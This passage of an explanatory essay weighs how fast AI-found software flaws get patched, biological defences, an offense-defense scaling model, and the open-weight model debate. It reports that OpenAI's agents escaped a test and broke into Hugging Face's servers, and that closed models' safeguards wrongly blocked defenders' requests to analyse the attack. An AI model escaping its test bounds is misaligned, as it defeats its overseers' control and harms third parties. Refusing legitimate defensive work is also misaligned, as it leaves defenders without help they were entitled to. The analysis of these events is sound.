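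Small hospitals and water companies with few technical staff are probably the last to secure their computers, so the average level of protection can look good while the most important targets stay exposed.

### How long a software repair takes

Someone has to find a flaw in a program, check that it is real, and write a patch to fix it. Distributors then pass the patch on, and every owner has to install it.

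Finding software flaws has become fast. In October 2026 OpenAI ran a model on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers use. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the ten-day scan found 2,300 candidate flaws, produced 948 working ways for an ordinary user to take over a machine, and cost about $1.2 million.

Writing a patch takes longer. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports an average of two weeks for serious flaws found by its Mythos Preview model. That average probably leaves out flaws that were still unpatched, which would make the true figure higher. By convention, people who find a flaw keep it secret for 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner.

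Distributing a fix adds further delay. Linux developers fixed another serious flaw in mid-October 2026. Hackaday reports that on 31 October two large distributors, Ubuntu and Red Hat, still listed their versions as vulnerable, and that a researcher had already seen scans that seemed to be looking for the flaw. Publishing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. WannaCry struck 59 days after Microsoft issued the patch that would have stopped it.

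Many firms also run old versions of software and fear that an upgrade will break something. IBM and Red Hat now rewrite patches to fit those versions, and have fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in widely used Java software, according to Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026). Customers of the programme get the patches directly, while everyone else waits for a public release.

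If a flaw took two weeks to patch, and the patch took two weeks to distribute and another two months to reach most owners, this would take about three months. That is slightly less than the shortest lag AISI measured for open-weight models in hacking. Anthropic and OpenAI have since tested whether defenders can work at that pace.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give Mythos Preview to selected defenders but not to the public. The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026), and about 50 organisations took part at the start. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 more in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In the same announcement, it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals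 would probably need tools this strong.

The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software in the first weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had used an older Anthropic model to find in an earlier version. Mozilla controls its own code and can send updates directly to users.

The work went much more slowly for open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals of the flaws its models have found in such software.

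| Open-source flaws by 2 November 2026 | Number | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Anthropic's models | 37,966 | 100% |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 13% |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 10% |
| Patched | 629 | 1.7% |

Most of the candidate flaws are probably real, since outside security firms confirmed 94% of the 6,376 they checked. Anthropic says this human checking limits how fast it can report them. Some maintainers had already asked the company in May to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

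VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, is harsher in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counted only 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger. That is lower than 629, probably because Anthropic withholds details until the disclosure period ends. Only 15 of the 217 had been added since 8 September, while Anthropic's models found almost 12,000 more candidates in the same period. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from a new Anthropic scanning service that leaves more of the checking to maintainers. They confirmed six as minor flaws and had not yet judged the other nine.

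VulnCheck also suggests that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, because attackers had used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to the company. This is weak evidence, because a dangerous flaw would also go unused if defenders patched it before attackers found it.

In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, which meant December at the earliest. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August, about four months after Glasswing began. Evaluators disagree about whether it matched Mythos Preview, but Anthropic concluded that comparable models had arrived. Anthropic's models had listed 26,153 candidate flaws in open-source software, and on 8 September VulnCheck found 202 marked as fixed. If Anthropic is right about GLM-5.3, less than 1% of the candidates had visibly been fixed when the delay ended, though the large companies had done far better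 with their own software.

### Daybreak

OpenAI launched its own programme, Daybreak, on 11 May 2026 and opened it more widely. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) describes a tiered system in which most defenders get a general model that refuses fewer security requests, while verified specialists get the stronger GPT-5.5-Cyber under closer monitoring. About thirty security companies can use the general model in the products they sell, so their customers benefit without controlling the model. Government defenders in Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea also received access. OpenAI later promised $1 billion in subsidised use over six months for essential services and organisations with little money. By November thousands of security professionals were taking part, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026).

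By June, OpenAI's scanning tool had examined more than 30,000 codebases. Human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 of its findings as fixed, and automated checks had marked more than 500,000. These are the company's own counts, and they don't show how many of the flaws were serious.

Patch the Planet, the part of Daybreak devoted to open-source software, gives a better comparison with Glasswing. Paid experts check each flaw, remove duplicates and help to write the patch before the maintainers have to deal with it. Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026) reports that on 25 October it had 1,995 findings in 68 projects, 679 finished patches and 466 accepted ones. Maintainers had accepted patches for 23% of the findings, compared with 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. The comparison is rough because the two programmes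 count differently and work with different projects, but it fits the view that maintainers lack labour more than information.

Fast patching also creates new faults. Trail of Bits, the security firm that runs Patch the Planet with OpenAI, found 21 faults in just over 130 accepted changes, but says none of the faults broke a security protection.

Reports conflict on the 948 Linux flaws. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, says developers had patched all of them by early November. Hackaday says OpenAI was still working with the developers to report and fix them, starting with the worst. Even if every flaw has a patch, system owners still have to install it.

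### Defences against a deliberate outbreak

Biological defences are harder to prepare during the buffer. Technicians can repair a software flaw in that time, but nobody can make a vaccine against a new germ until somebody has the germ or its genetic sequence, which usually happens only after an outbreak has begun and the buffer is over.

The Covid-19 pandemic shows how long a defence can take to develop. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine in December, almost eleven months later. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international body that funds vaccines, wants to cut this to 100 days. Even that would be slow for a disease that spreads quickly, and factories would then have to make billions of doses.

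| Defence | Time needed | Can it be ready before an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a new disease | About a month for Covid-19, from the first known illnesses to the first official report | Yes, if laboratories routinely test patients and sewage |
| Vaccine for a specific germ | Almost 11 months for Covid-19, with a target of 100 days | Not the vaccine itself, but factories and general designs can be |
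| Respirators and other protective equipment | Days from a stockpile, months if factories have to expand | Yes |
| Cleaner indoor air | Days for portable filters, years to refit a country's buildings | Yes |

A buffer is most useful for defences that work against many germs. Respirators and air filters protect people from both ordinary flu and engineered germs, so the money isn't wasted if no attack comes. Early detection is more valuable when cases grow exponentially. If cases double every five days, finding an outbreak ten days sooner means there are a quarter as many cases to deal with.

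These measures need money and upkeep more than new inventions. The United States handed out most of its stockpiled respirators during the 2009 flu pandemic and had not replaced most of them when Covid-19 arrived. Open-weight models have recently lagged the leading models by four to eight months, which is enough time to buy respirators but not to refit buildings. Attackers also need laboratory skill, which adds time, though nobody has measured how much.

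The case for restriction is strongest here. Toner's own list of biological measures includes stricter screening of DNA orders, which restricts access, along with stockpiles, disease monitoring and vaccines that work against many strains.

### When attackers and defenders both improve

The delay eventually ends, and attackers and defenders then have the same tools. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe examine what happens as both sides invest more. In their simple models of invasions and cyberattacks, increased investment by both sides favours the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high. They call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

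In a ground invasion, a small army can't guard a long border, so an equally small attacker finds a gap. If both armies keep growing, the defender can eventually cover the whole border, leaving no gaps for extra attacking troops.

Software follows a similar pattern if it contains a limited number of flaws. Suppose a program has V flaws and each side independently finds a share f of them. If the defender repairs everything it finds, the attacker has V × f × (1 − f) usable flaws on average. That number rises until each side finds half of the flaws, and then falls. The table uses a program with 100 flaws and adds a case in which the defender repairs only 12% of what it finds, the share of the open-source flaws Anthropic reported that had patches by November.

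| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if the defender repairs all it finds | Usable flaws if the defender repairs 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 47 |
| 90% | 9 | 80 |
| 99% | 1 | 87 |

If the defender repairs only 12% of the flaws it finds, better tools for both sides keep helping the attacker. For a repaired share s, the number of usable flaws is V × f × (1 − s × f), where V is the total number of flaws and f is the share each side finds. The share s must be above one half for this number to start falling before both sides have found every flaw. The 12% figure is probably too low, since many of the reports were recent, but repairing flaws quickly clearly matters as much as finding them.

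The model predicts that sharing a moderately good tool with everyone can do more harm than sharing an excellent one, because a moderate tool raises both sides to the middle of the table. It also predicts less harm if defenders get the tool first. If the defender has already found and repaired 90% of the flaws when attackers become able to find half, the attackers have about 5 usable flaws, instead of the 25 they would have if the defender had also found and repaired only half.

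Programmers add new flaws whenever they write new code, which helps attackers unless defenders check the code with the same tools before release. But attackers and defenders who use similar models probably find many of the same flaws, which helps defenders. Two days before a hacking contest in Berlin, Mozilla patched a Firefox flaw that had been found with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and five of the six teams that had entered to attack Firefox then withdrew (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Several of them had probably relied on that flaw, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

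The model fits biology less well. Defenders have no short list of possible germs to work through, and an attacker may be able to change a germ faster than scientists can change a vaccine. Filtering the air comes closer to a complete defence, because it removes any germ that travels through the air.

### Should every defender have the strongest tools?

In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed an open letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. As quoted in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the signatories conceded that the models have "real and distinct risks", but argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that open weights let more people find and fix flaws. They also said that open weights strengthen competition and so keep a few companies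 from capturing the gains from AI, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*.

Their best example came the same month, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face's staff asked closed models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, to help analyse the attackers' methods, but the models' safeguards wrongly classified the requests as an attack and blocked them. The staff used open-weight models instead.

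A defender's request can look the same as an attacker's, so any safeguard strict enough to stop most attackers will sometimes stop defenders too. Programmes such as Daybreak avoid this by checking who the user is, but an organisation has to enrol before an emergency. The Vanguard USA reports that some security researchers still feel at a disadvantage, because Daybreak's ordinary tier limits them while attackers use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

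The counterargument is that publishing a model gives attackers the same tool, with safeguards they can remove. CBS News reports that Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its head, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, writing that "the opposite" seemed at least as likely. Both sides have commercial interests in the question, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

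The Hugging Face case supports keeping existing open-weight models available. It doesn't show that developers should release their strongest new models immediately, because the models that helped Hugging Face were already public and verifying defenders faster might have worked as well. Verified access, though, reaches only the people a company chooses. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO and the French, German and Polish cyber agencies among the company's European partners, but a small water company may not know that such a programme exists.

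The scaling model suggests that much of this dispute is about timing. Publishing a hacking model helps attackers most before defenders have repaired the flaws it can find, and does much less harm afterwards. A developer could open access in stages, each tied to the share of known flaws that owners have repaired. But a rival could publish an equally capable model before the repairs were done, as Z.ai may have done with GLM-5.3.
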